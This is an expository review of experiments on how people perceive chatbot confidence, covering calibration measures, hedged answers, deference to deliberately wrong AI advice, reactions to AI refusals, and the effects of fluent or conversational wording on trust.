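Suppose someone gives each of 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right. They give each of another 10 answers a 50% chance, and half of those are right. The error, which would be zero if their ratings matched the results exactly, is 30/40 × 0.3 + 10/40 × 0 = 0.225.

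The other measure, known as AUC (area under the curve), captures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Someone can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a person who calls coin tosses and is always 50% sure has no calibration error, but can't tell the right calls from the wrong ones.

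Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference in calibration error between people and the model, and "discrimination gap" for the difference in AUC. The last column of the table covers a version with adjusted wording.

| | Model's own confidence | People, usual explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
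| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When people saw the usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence scores separated the two fairly well. People also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

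The calibration gap partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o's accuracy was 63% in the experiment, compared with 85% on a broad sample of trivia. Anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions explains the discrimination gap less easily, because AUC depends only on which answers people trusted more than others, not on how high their ratings were overall.

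### Confident phrases and longer explanations

In a further experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how the models presented their answers. A response could begin "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and its explanation could be long, short or left out. For GPT-3.5, long explanations were typically 115 words and short ones 34.

People's confidence rose with each step up in the certainty of the wording. They were also more confident when the answer came with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The extra words couldn't have made the answer more accurate, because the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the explanation. They didn't help people spot mistakes either. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

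Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. They suggest that training on human preferences may also encourage this, since people tend to prefer detailed answers. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it then produces text that fits it. The experiment doesn't test either idea.

The effect of the phrases is hard to isolate, because the prompts asked the models to explain why they were unsure, which gave readers other reasons for doubt. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. The correct answer was that they then have the same velocity, but one hedged explanation said they might be moving in different directions. A shorter one ended by recommending another option. To check the effect of tone, the researchers had the models rewrite their original explanations to sound more or less certain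 and showed them to 81 other people. The results were similar, so tone does seem to matter.

### Matching the words to the number

If people respond to phrases, a chatbot could say "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect without building such a chatbot. They had already shown each answer with different phrases to different people, so they kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they paired "not sure" with confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" with 65–75% and "sure" with anything higher.

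As the table shows, both measures improved for all three models, though people were still worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But people's calibration error averaged 0.20 and their AUC 0.65 across all the cut-offs tried for GPT-3.5, and both were still better than with the usual explanations.

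On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to pick an answer themselves. Matched wording made them better at judging when the model was right but did not make their own answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%.

The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. Someone who learns that answer A is doubtful still has to choose among B, C and D. An honest expression of doubt is most useful to people who can find the answer elsewhere. In the game that Zhou and colleagues devised, people could look the answer up instead, and good signals led to nearly perfect decisions.

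### Confidence that people read into a machine

People attribute confidence even to a machine that uses no words. In the first of Colombatto and Fleming's seven experiments, 113 people watched an agent decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly another person in some rounds and a robot in others. Although the researchers generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, from an earlier participant's records, people rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

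Participants judged faster choices to be more confident. Speed affected their ratings of both agents, but the effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot. This inference is sensible with people, because those who hesitate are often unsure. A chatbot's speed also depends on the hardware, how busy the service is and how long it has been set to reason, so a quick reply is a poor sign that the answer is right. These agents only made silent choices, and speed may matter less when people have a written answer to judge.

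The gap between machine and human persisted when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It was smaller in a quiz about which of two countries had more people, where the algorithm scored 63 and the person 59. In another experiment, which used the two-step design, participants switched their answers about 30% of the time when an agent's advice contradicted them. They switched more often for the algorithm than for the person, although both gave equally accurate advice.

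In one task, where the agents had to name the emotion on a face, people attributed about as much confidence overall to the algorithm as to the person. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to agents they expect to be skilled, and that they expect machines to be good at detecting patterns but not at reading faces.

Their last experiment tested this idea with two algorithms. Participants first watched one get 79% of its choices right and the other 54%. Both then got 65% right, and participants rated each algorithm's confidence without being told which choices were correct. The algorithm with the better record scored 59 and the other 55. Because the researchers had controlled the record, this modest difference must have come from what participants believed about each algorithm's accuracy.

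People can also apply the confidence heuristic in reverse, inferring that a speaker is certain because they assume the speaker is knowledgeable. Someone reading a chatbot's plain answer may make both inferences, taking its flat tone for certainty because they expect the chatbot to know, and then treating that certainty as a further reason to believe the answer.

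## An experiment with "I'm not sure, but"

If readers take a flat tone for certainty, the obvious remedy is to make doubtful answers sound doubtful. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest way to do this, opening the answer with a hedge. They compared first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", which present the chatbot as unsure, with impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but", which present the matter itself as unclear.

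### Eight medical questions

The researchers wanted yes/no questions that most people couldn't answer from memory and that a quick web search wouldn't settle. One was whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved spironolactone, a blood-pressure drug, for treating acne. In July 2023 they put such questions to Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, and kept its answers almost word for word, including the links. They chose four questions that the chatbot had got right and four that it had got wrong. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the eight, so someone who always agreed with the chatbot, or always said "yes", would score 50%.

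The chatbot got the acne question wrong. Its answer without a hedge began "Yes, Spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne." The first-person version began "I'm not sure, but it seems like Spironolactone is" and was otherwise the same.

In September 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 404 paid online workers in the United States to four groups to answer the eight questions: 104 people saw AI answers without hedges, 92 saw first-person hedges, 94 saw impersonal hedges and 114 saw no AI answers. In the two hedge groups, only four of the eight answers had a hedge. Everyone could search the web. All three AI groups had read a general warning that the system's responses could be wrong even when they sounded convincing, so the experiment measures what a hedge adds to that warning.

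Participants answered each question only once, after reading the AI's answer, so the group without AI shows how often people would have reached the same answer anyway.

### Less agreement and more right answers

The figures below are estimates that account for differences between participants and between questions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no hedges, which means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

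| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |

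First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedge groups directly, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly, so the results don't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". The two groups did differ in how willing they were to use the system.

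People without AI were the most accurate and took 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for the group that saw plain answers. They used a web search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the plain-answer group. For many people, the chatbot's answer seems to have replaced a search that would have helped them more. First-person hedges restored most of the accuracy lost with the AI, but the chatbot was wrong half the time, so it was easy to improve on.

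### Hedges that carried no information

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. Right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged, so readers could not use "I'm not sure" to tell whether a particular answer was wrong. Accuracy was therefore similar on hedged and unhedged answers. It was 75.7% and 73.6%, respectively, in the first-person group, and 70.3% and 69.4% in the impersonal group.

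For the hedges to make the first-person group more accurate, people in it must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because rejecting answers at random doesn't help when half of them are right. They can't have learned which answers were right from the hedges themselves.

Participants in the first-person group reported using their own web searches to check 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. Thirteen participants across the two hedge groups wrote that the hedging had prompted them to search.

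Others may have read more carefully, since some of the wrong answers came with explanations that didn't support them. One answer denied that the allergy medicine Benadryl contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, then explained that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort a steroid. Another question was whether deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. The answer was "Yes", followed by a statement that it is a *serious* side effect, with a link to a law firm's page about lawsuits. The experiment didn't measure how closely people read, so this explanation is a guess.

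The hedge also replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so readers of a hedged answer had to work out the verdict from the sentence. This might have slowed them down whether or not they noticed the doubt. The design can't separate the effect of adding the hedge from the effect of removing the "Yes" or "No".

### General caution

If hedges make people more careful with everything a chatbot writes, people should also be more careful with answers that have no hedge. An exploratory analysis, which the researchers hadn't planned in advance as a test, lets us check this. The table restates its results as the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that people followed. The last column gives the ratio of these shares, which Bo and colleagues use to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

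| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-hedge group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.6 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.4 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 1.6 |

People in the first-person group followed 56.4% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while the no-hedge group followed 67.0%. The wording of these answers was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the gap of about 11 points. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people warier of the rest. The first-person group followed wrong answers with a hedge even less often, by a further 8 points, but only half the answers had one, so this lowered the group's average by another 4 points.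 On these figures, general caution accounts for about 11 of the 15 points by which first-person hedges reduced overreliance.

Impersonal hedges had no such spillover. The group that saw them followed unhedged wrong answers as often as the no-hedge group did. They followed fewer wrong answers only when a hedge was present, and then they also rejected more right answers.

Participants' comments about the hedges may explain why. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Someone who doubts the system, rather than just its answer to one question, has reason to be careful with its next answer too. But each group had only about 90 people, and everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so both the spillover and the difference between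 the two wordings could be partly due to chance.

### If most of the answers had been right

Few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, but the same rates give a rough estimate for a better one. If nine answers in ten were right and people behaved as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 83% without hedges and 86% with first-person hedges. The benefit would shrink to 3 points because there would be fewer wrong answers to catch.

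For a single answer, a hedge could even do harm. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, a hedge placed at random changes accuracy on the answers that carry it by:

gain on wrong answers × (1 − *a*) − loss on right answers × *a*

In the impersonal group, hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, so they break even when about 57% of answers are right. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered it by 3.7, so they break even at roughly 70%. Above those levels, hedges added at random would lower accuracy on the hedged answers. The estimates are shaky, but they make it hard to recommend a blanket "I'm not sure" for a system that is usually right.

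When models hedge unprompted, though, their answers are less likely to be right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were right 36% of the time and their unhedged answers 60% of the time. Because 36% is well below both break-even points, hedges like these should help. They would still miss most mistakes, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) show that the effect of hedges depends heavily on where they appear. Their 210 participants judged whether an AI partner had picked the right piece in a puzzle. People who saw only its usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves. When the message described the piece precisely and hedged only on wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The researchers could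 place those hedges perfectly because they knew the solution. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which only weakly predicted its mistakes, could do more harm than good.

### What newer studies add

Participants read fixed texts and never talked to the chatbot, so its age matters less than it would if they had. But the texts contain the kinds of mistakes a chatbot made in 2023. If current models contradict themselves less often, careful reading will catch fewer of their errors. The participants were also light users, who on average used chatbots between once and four times a month. People who use one every day have had far more chances to form their own view of when it is wrong, so a hedge may change their minds less.

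In the closest follow-up, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They kept the format of Kim and colleagues' experiment, and half the answers were again wrong. Instead of hedging phrases, they showed the model's uncertainty as a score for the whole answer, as scores for its separate claims or as highlighting on individual words. None of these made people significantly more accurate, and highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, since scores and highlighting may affect people quite differently from a sentence that opens with doubt. But their main result still lacks a close replication with a newer model.

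A hedge can only work if people notice it. About nine in ten participants in the two hedge groups said they noticed the system's expression of uncertainty, which isn't surprising because it came in the first few words. Subtler wording may pass unnoticed. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated 15 invented medical conversations and generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even where its wording was tentative. That study is weak evidence about tone, because tone wasn't varied separately from accuracy and disclaimers, and participants said what they would do instead of being observed.

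### "I" or "the system"

A master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark also looked at who appears to be doubting. As Witten (2025), in *How the chatbot earns your Trust*, describes it, the students Cecilie Ellegaard Jacobsen, Emma Holtegaard Hansen and Tania Argot had 24 people answer 20 yes/no questions on music, health, geography and physics. Participants used a chatbot based on ChatGPT, which answered in four styles:

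| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | "I'm sure that…" | "I think maybe…" |
| **Impersonal** | "The system has found that…" | "The system may have found that…" |

Participants rated the confident chatbot as more competent and more often chose it as their main source. They could also look at Google's top search result, and many trusted it more than the chatbot even when the two agreed. Reactions to doubt varied. One participant thought "I'm not sure" sounded honest, while another lost trust as soon as the chatbot became too assertive.

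People's choice of source differed most clearly between the uncertain "I" and the confident "system" styles. Those styles differ in both certainty and pronoun, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Everyone saw all four styles, which makes better use of a small group, but 24 people are still too few to settle how certainty and pronoun combine.

The thesis fits the finding that people turn to other sources when a chatbot expresses doubt in the first person. The students recorded which source people chose and how sure they felt, but they didn't measure whether doubt led to better answers. Google's result was also wrong about half the time in their experiment, so switching to Google because the chatbot expressed doubt did not necessarily lead to a better answer.

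### Why a company might leave the hedge out

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. Willingness fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on the five-point scale, even though beliefs about the system's competence, honesty and good intentions, taken together, hardly changed. Agreement with the statement "I can always rely on AI system A to find information" dropped from 3.46 to 2.97. One participant found the system "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it.

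That is a sensible response to a chatbot that gets half its answers wrong, but it may lose the company a customer. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), the software executive Tim Sanders argued that AI companies have no real incentive to show how confident a model is: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." This is one executive's opinion, and the experiment measured what people said after about 20 minutes, not whether they stopped using a product. A rival chatbot that is confidently wrong could also lose users once they discover its errors.

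Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use the system, which was 3.36, slightly higher than with no hedges. A company that wants to sound careful without putting people off therefore has reason to choose "It's unclear, but", although the evidence that this wording improves people's answers is weaker.

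## Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can accept it, pick another or decline to answer. Psychologists call this last option judgment suspension. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people suspend judgment when an AI offers an answer.

In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* and what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their own answers and were free to decline. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and phrases like "I don't know" as judgment suspension, but counted a tentative "green?" as an answer.

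Some randomly chosen participants got advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was almost always wrong about these details. It put a boar, a crocodile or a wolf on the pirate ship instead of a sea monster. One answer had Monica Bellucci starring in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* and driving an Alfa Romeo. The film stars Paola Cortellesi, who drives a Toyota.

### Why the advice had to be wrong

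People with a reliable adviser should say "I don't know" less often, because they can find out. If the advice in these experiments had been good, fewer "I don't know" answers could have meant that people were either delegating sensibly or deferring without thought. With bad advice, delegating brings no benefit, and most of the "I don't know" answers that people give up become mistakes.

The model ran live in the first experiment and failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. From then on, the researchers showed one of three recorded answers to each question, chosen at random. The table gives the share of questions that people declined when no money depended on their answers.

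| Study | Participants | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | Recorded, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

The 17% figure may be low because Study 2 asked people after every question how confident they were in their answer, which may have encouraged them to guess. When Study 3 dropped the confidence question, the figure rose again. So the rate without AI depends on how the questionnaire is designed, but the rate with AI was close to zero every time.

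### More answers, fewer of them right

Study 3 shows what people did instead of declining. The last column is what remains after subtracting the first two from 100%.

| Study 3, no payments | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| With AI | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points match the fall in declined questions, and the other 17 match a fall in right answers. Some people must therefore have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. Across Studies 2 to 4, when there were no payments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

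People without AI also had some idea of what they didn't know. In Study 3, when they did answer, they were correct about 41% of the time, compared with 11% for people with AI.

The paper doesn't report how often people copied the advice, but the accuracy scores give some indication. Of the 18 recorded answers, only one, a green turtle in the animated film *Momo*, counts as right under the researchers' scoring. Someone who copied every answer word for word would average about 6%, and someone who shortened "white uniforms with dark blue trim" to "white" would do a little better. In Study 4, where everyone in the AI group saw the advice, accuracy was 7%.

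Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with older research, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. The comparison is loose, because people in those studies usually had their own estimate to defend, while few people have a firm view on the pirate ship.

In Study 2, people with AI were more confident than people without it but less accurate. They rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without AI, and got 10% of the questions right, compared with 28%. The paper's abstract describes confidence as having "nearly doubled", but 75.9 is about two and a half times 29.6. "Nearly doubled" fits only the groups with money at stake, where confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

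### Ten cents either way

A wrong guess carried no penalty in the first two experiments, so participants had little reason to decline to answer. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Many participants would have done better to leave every question blank. At the average rates in Study 3, a participant would lose about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

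Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that payments would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. This interaction didn't appear in any of the three studies. In Study 2, payments made no clear difference to how often people declined, perhaps because the instructions mentioned them only once. When Study 3 repeated the payment rule with every question, the rate of declining rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it.

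Those increases, of 9 and 6 percentage points, are close enough that the difference could be chance. They differ much more in relative terms, because the rate more than quadrupled with AI and grew by less than a third without it. Neither comparison supports the prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money.

Payments made people with AI more accurate, by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in each study. Payments also led them to ask for advice less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions in Study 3 instead of 5.3. People without AI became more accurate only in Study 2. In Study 4, payments raised accuracy from 7% to 14% with AI and left it at 27% without. One sentence in the paper's results for Study 4 has this reversed, with incentives helping when AI advice is "unavailable", but the figures and the surrounding text contradict it.

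Press reports can mix baselines from different studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* compares the 8% from Study 3 with a 44% rate of declining without AI from Study 1b, which had different participants and no payments. The matching figure from Study 3 is 41%.

### Advice that nobody asked for

People who request advice may feel committed to using it, so Study 4 removed the request and displayed an answer beside every question. Judgment suspension fell from 35% to 1% without payments and from 39% to 7% with them, much as in Study 3. People in the earlier studies had asked for advice on about five out of six questions, so showing it automatically changed little of what they saw.

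In Study 4, the advice appeared without people asking for it, yet payments still doubled their accuracy. The payments must have changed how people treated an answer that was already on the screen.

Many people now see AI answers as summaries above ordinary search results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* tested such summaries on 2,004 people who saw search results about disputed health issues. In that 2025 experiment, the summaries shifted people's attitudes, intentions and support for policies.

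A field experiment described in ProMarket followed more than 1,000 people for two weeks in early 2026 and used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from some of them. When a summary appeared, clicks on ordinary links to other sites fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. People who don't visit other sites have fewer chances to notice a mistake in the summary, but many may have found a correct answer sooner.

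### A lower bar or a stronger belief

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a ready answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler possibility is that people keep the same threshold but believe the AI is probably right, so more of their answers meet it.

People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, well above the 50% at which answering starts to pay. If that number roughly reflects how likely they thought they were to be right, then answering was the right decision given what they believed, and their mistake was overestimating their chances.

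Participants' experience with other chatbots may have given them good reason to expect a correct answer. Nobody told them that the model was bad at these questions, and they didn't learn their scores as they went along. The researchers put the same questions to three leading models in July 2026. By the paper's answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got five of the six right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three, and all three models got the question about the car wrong.

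The wrong advice therefore shows how harmful deference can be when people can't tell that a question is beyond an AI's ability, but it doesn't show that they would have deferred if they had known. The two explanations call for different remedies. If people overestimate the AI, accurate information about its record should restore some of their "I don't know" answers. If a fluent answer stops them from asking themselves whether they know, that information may not be enough. Marcoccia and colleagues list trust, less perceived downside to answering and fluency as possible causes, and leave it to future work to distinguish between them.

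The experiments also can't show how much a confident tone contributed, because they varied whether an answer was available and no group saw the same answers with a hedge. If the answer had been "I'm not sure, but it may be a boar", people might have left more blanks, or they might have typed "boar" anyway.

Another limitation is that Marcoccia and colleagues tested only questions about films, though they see no reason why the effect should be specific to films. Few people mind being wrong about a film, and a patient with a question about a drug might be more willing to admit ignorance. The researchers also didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere, so they can't tell whether those who resisted the advice had checked it or just trusted their memory.

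### When the advice is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the AI's accuracy in three earlier experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

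Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation, so each participant received both good and bad advice without knowing which was which.

In the first experiment, people opened the chat for a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. People without AI answered 46% of the puzzles correctly. People with AI available answered 71% correctly where the chatbot was set to be right and 32% where it was set to be wrong.

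Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% follow rate overstates the evidence for it. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants who gave the same answer as the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. Others may have thought hard and still found the explanation convincing. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the advice misled people, because the 46% comes from people who worked on the puzzles alone.

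Access to this unreliable chatbot did more good than harm overall. If the chatbot was right half the time, people with access averaged about 51% accuracy, compared with 46% for people without it. On these figures, access to a chatbot that was right only about 36% of the time would leave average accuracy unchanged, provided people treated its answers in the same way. The film experiments deliberately used a chatbot that was right far less often than that.

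Confidence rose more than accuracy did. It averaged 65% without AI and 77% with it, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to 26. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more bad advice.

In this study, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI did open the chat more often and follow more of its wrong answers. However, they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

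Shaw and Nave didn't measure whether people suspended judgment, so their results can't show whether people would have declined the puzzles. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neither their study nor the film experiments tested whether human-like cues cause the deference.

### Paying people to think

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right.

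| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, once consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, once consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People became more discerning, following more of the right advice and much less of the wrong. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.1 to 1.6. But accuracy without AI rose even more than accuracy with bad advice, so the accuracy lost to bad advice, compared with working alone, grew from about 12 points to 19. The figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people directly that the chatbot made mistakes.

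Why should money matter at all? Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that even a perfectly informed person may rationally follow an AI that is less accurate than they are, because working out the answer takes effort. In their model, it pays to accept the AI's answer when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

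Suppose the reward and the penalty are 10 cents each, and solving the problem takes effort worth 2 cents. The last term is then 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1, so someone with an 80% chance of solving the problem alone should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. Higher stakes shrink the last term, which fits the finding that people with money at stake asked for less film advice.

Holstein and colleagues used bonuses to try to change how much people relied on an AI. Their 180 participants identified distorted photographs with the AI's help. One group earned a bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves, and another could earn it only where the AI was unsure. Limiting the bonus to those cases reduced overreliance and improved results, while offering it on every answer led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

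Paying people for accuracy doesn't always stop them from relying too much on AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy made unassisted people better on examples that the AI had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but it didn't significantly reduce overreliance among those who had the AI's help. Outside experiments, people aren't paid to doubt a chatbot, so they have to notice for themselves when an answer matters enough to check.

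### When the chatbot declines

A chatbot could spare people some of these mistakes by saying "I don't know". Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react when it does. Each of their 599 participants rated 18 AI responses to general questions about subjects such as health and law. Some responses were correct and some were false. Depending on the participant's group, the AI never, occasionally or often declined to answer.

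People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied when the AI declined to answer, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a brief reason, such as conflicting information, made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent.

Participants rated the responses but didn't have to act on them, so a false answer had no consequences for them. They might have valued a refusal more if they had been about to take a pill. Still, developers train chatbots partly on ratings like these. Participants also rated the answers of an AI that declined some questions as no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered.

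## Fluent, conversational and warm answers

A chatbot can be convincing in other ways than by sounding certain. People often say that chatbots have a "confident tone", but the phrase covers at least three qualities that a developer could change separately. Suppose someone asks when a museum opens on Sundays:

- Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds. "It definitely opens at nine" has more of it than "It may open at nine".
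- Fluency is how easily the text reads. "The museum opens at nine on Sundays" is more fluent than "Nine is, as regards Sundays, the hour of the museum's opening", though both are equally definite.
- Warmth is friendliness towards the reader, as in "Great question! It opens at nine. Enjoy your visit!"

An answer's warmth can vary independently of how confident it sounds. The experiments with hedges mainly changed that confidence. Other researchers have varied how friendly or conversational a chatbot is without making it more accurate.

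### Easy reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency". People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to read. In a 1999 experiment cited in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* (Vidotto, 2026), the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily readable statements true more often. The colour of the print has no bearing on geography, so people must have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth.

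In everyday life, it makes some sense to trust a statement that is easy to read. People take in a statement more easily when they have met it before, and repeated statements are often true. Clumsy prose can also come from a writer who doesn't know the subject. But a chatbot's made-up answers read as smoothly as its correct ones, and Vidotto writes that readers with no way to check them take the form of an answer as proof.

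Some chatbot users describe their trust in similar terms. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2025 study in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several said the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". However, an answer can sound reasonable because of what it claims as well as how it reads. Reber and Schwarz could isolate ease of reading because they changed only the colour, whereas a chatbot and a search engine differ in many ways.

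*Why we believe chatbots* proposes that people apply their social habits to machines that behave like people, and so take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence. If so, a chatbot's warmth and conversational manner could raise trust even when its prose is no easier to read.

### Ginger instead of chemotherapy

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false health advice. They told 477 participants that they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a list and got a reply containing misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was. Participants who got the more conversational replies rated the information as more credible.

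Liao and Sundar explain the result with the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines, unlike humans, are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. But people also tend to think machines are more accurate and objective than humans. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether people trust an AI fact-checker more for its accuracy or less because weighing evidence takes judgment. Colombatto and Fleming's experiments showed a similar split, with people attributing extra confidence to an algorithm that looked for patterns but not to one that read faces.

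In Liao and Sundar's account, the conversational style made the negative belief less active, and trust rose as a result. They randomly assigned the style but not the belief, so the evidence that the style raises trust is stronger than the evidence for why it does.

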